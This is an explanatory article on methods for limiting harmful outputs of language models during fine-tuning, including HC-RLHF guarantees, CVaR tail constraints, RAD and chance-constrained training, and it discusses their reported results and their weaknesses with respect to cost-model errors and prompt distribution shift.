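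At a 90 per cent confidence level, at most one run in ten should end with the method accepting a model that breaks the average limit. None of 30 trial runs did. If the true failure rate were 10 per cent, 30 runs without a failure would occur about 4 per cent of the time.

The guarantee covers errors in estimating the mean but does not rule out rare harmful answers. Suppose model A from the earlier example produced its three costs equally often. In a test on 4,000 answers, the upper bound on its mean cost would be about −1.8, so it would pass a limit of zero even though a third of its answers were harmful. The penalty on the standard deviation may discourage such a spread in costs during training, but the final test does not check for it.

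The cost model rated at least 97 per cent of HC-RLHF's answers as safe on all three models tested. GPT-4 also compared answers to 100 new prompts from models based on Llama3.2-3B, one trained with HC-RLHF and the other with Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF won 55 comparisons and lost 30 on helpfulness, and won 46 and lost 29 on harmlessness. Chance alone could produce a harmlessness lead this large about one time in twenty.

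### Two kinds of randomness

A worst-case limit for language models can cover randomness in both the prompts users send and the answers the model samples. Suppose a harmful answer has a cost of 10 and a harmless one has a cost of 0. One model always answers a particular tenth of prompts harmfully and the rest harmlessly, while another has a one-in-ten chance of answering any prompt harmfully. When all the answers are pooled, the average cost of the worst tenth (CVaR-0.1) is 10 for both models.

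The results differ if the researcher computes CVaR-0.1 separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. The first model scores 10 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1. The second scores 10 on every prompt. Averaging over prompts therefore again lets low scores on some prompts offset high scores on others, which a tail measure is meant to prevent.

Anyone who discovers a bad prompt for the first model can get a harmful answer every time. With the second model, a user can keep asking, and ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer. A developer can reduce the second model's risk by making its choice of words less random, but this doesn't help with prompts whose most likely answer is harmful. Developers can't distinguish the two models with a test that samples only one answer per prompt.

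### Limiting the tail

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the version that averages over prompts. For each prompt, the method maximises the average score of the worst α fraction of sampled answers. The user can choose α when running the model, so a medical service could set a stricter level than a story-writing tool. The method builds on *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), which trains a model for one fixed risk level.

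Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, at fixed levels of 0.1 and 0.9. On a task that rewarded positive film reviews, the stricter model averaged 0.66 over the worst fifth of answers, and the milder one averaged 0.29. Over the worst four-fifths, the stricter model averaged 0.79 and the milder one 0.89. As expected, the stricter model did better on the worst answers and less well on typical ones, although the difference over the worst four-fifths is well within the variation between runs.

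On the safety task, where the score is minus the harm cost, the stricter model did better. It scored 8.5 against 5.6 over the worst fifth, and 9.1 against 8.7 over the worst four-fifths. The adjustable model came within about 0.04 points of the best separately trained models. But this task scores only harmlessness, so a model that refused every request could do well, and the results don't measure the loss of helpfulness. The scores are also averages over prompts, so they could be high even if some individual prompts led to very harmful answers.

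Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, pool costs over prompts and answers. Their method, RAD, compares the new model's costs with those of the starting model, quantile by quantile:

∫ w(u) max(q_ref(u) − q(u), 0) du ≥ κ, with u running from 0 to 1.

Here q(u) and q_ref(u) are the u-quantiles of cost for the new and starting models, κ is the required improvement, and w(u) weights the quantiles as in a spectral risk measure.

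The formula includes quantiles that improve but leaves out those that get worse. Suppose the starting model has costs of −5, 0 and 5 in equal shares, and training changes them to −35, 0 and 15. With equal weights, the counted improvement is 30/3 = 10, which meets a requirement of κ = 10 even though the worst third has become more harmful. The constraint guarantees that weighted cost falls by the full κ only if no weighted quantile gets worse. Here the mean falls by only 6.7, and a larger increase in the worst third could make it rise. Chittepu and colleagues report that such increases typically shrink towards zero as training proceeds.

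They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B with several sets of weights and three seeds each. The table compares three of them with Safe RLHF, which gave safe answers 93 per cent of the time. A positive reduction means a lower cost than Safe RLHF, and the units of cost depend on the weights.

| RAD weights | Safe answers | Reduction in mean cost | Reduction in weighted cost | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
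| Equal | 92% | 7.9 ± 11.2 | 7.9 ± 11.2 | Similar |
| Highest costs only (CVaR) | 97% | −12.5 ± 2.8 | 56.6 ± 10.4 | Lower |
| Rising exponentially with cost rank | 96% | 8.2 ± 11.0 | 22.2 ± 10.0 | Similar |

Among these language models, the CVaR version is the clearest example of a tail limit selecting a different policy than an average limit would. It had less harm in the tail than Safe RLHF but more harm on average, and its answers were less helpful. The exponential weights reduced the weighted cost without a clear loss of helpfulness, so a designer may be able to improve the tail without ignoring the rest of the distribution.

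### Keeping a model safe during later training

Training a safe model on a new task can make it harmful again. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) limit this damage by adding a chance constraint to supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to copy example answers rather than to earn reward. The constraint applies to a fixed set of prompts with safe answers, and allows at most 5 per cent of these answers to become less likely by more than a set amount.

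A yes-or-no count provides no gradient for training, so they replace it with a smooth upper bound. With their settings, the bound reduces to a limit on the average of max(Δ, 0), where Δ is the increase in an example's loss. Like RePO, this limit does not reward making an already safe example safer. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) also puts a separate limit on each training example and penalises any relaxation of those limits.

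Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on new tasks in which half of the training examples were harmful. A separate classifier estimated the probability that the models' answers to 700 new prompts were harmful. The results for Qwen-3.5-4B follow.

| Task and training | Accuracy | Harmful answers | 90th percentile of harm probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, before | 94.0% | 35.0% | 0.74 |
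| Sentiment, ordinary training | 97.3% | 54.6% | 0.89 |
| Sentiment, chance constraint | 95.7% | 34.0% | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, before | 17.0% | 35.0% | 0.74 |
| Mathematics, ordinary training | 63.3% | 63.7% | 0.95 |
| Mathematics, chance constraint | 26.7% | 36.0% | 0.78 |

The safety limit reduced performance little on the sentiment task, but in mathematics the constrained model gained only about a fifth as much accuracy as the ordinary one. The limit is also relative to the starting model, and both that model and the constrained one gave harmful answers to about a third of the test prompts.

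### When the cost model is wrong

The simulators counted violations exactly, but a cost model only predicts the cost of a language model's answers. A limit on the tail of the cost distribution therefore depends on how accurate the cost model is for rare answers. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8 per cent of answers correctly.

Suppose that such a model errs equally often on harmful and harmless answers, and that 25 of 1,000 answers are harmful. It would flag about 21 of the harmful answers and 138 of the harmless ones. The tenth of answers that it scores as worst could then be mostly false alarms, and training on them would make harmless answers more cautious. The harmful answers that the cost model missed would receive no penalty. The highest scores may be more reliable than this calculation assumes, but average accuracy does not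 show that they are.

The RePO results show that the choice of judge can change the ranking. On Alpaca-7B, the cost model rated Safe RLHF as safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rated SACPO as safer. The two judges scored answers to different prompts, which may explain the reversal, but RePO and Safe RLHF were also trained against the cost model that scored them. Several of these studies also rely on data from *BeaverTails* (2023), so they may share its errors. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring a set of answers to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, but leave this to future work.

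### When users send different prompts

A tail measure also depends on how often each prompt appears in the test. Suppose 0.1 per cent of test prompts get answers with a cost of 20, and all other answers cost −10. The worst 1 per cent of answers then has an average cost of −7, which is within a budget of zero. If users send those prompts ten times as often, the average for the worst 1 per cent rises to 20, although the model has not changed.

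Such a shift is likely because people who want harmful answers look for prompts that produce them. HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that prompts in use have the same distribution as those in training. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that harmful prompts may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. A limit on every answer doesn't depend on how common each prompt is, but training can enforce it only on the prompts it includes.

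Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues tested RAD on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts they had not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29 per cent of comparisons and more harmful in 25 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between seeds. The exponential version did better, with 28 per cent wins and 20 per cent losses. RAD therefore had at most a modest advantage on unfamiliar prompts, despite its large reduction in tail cost on familiar ones.
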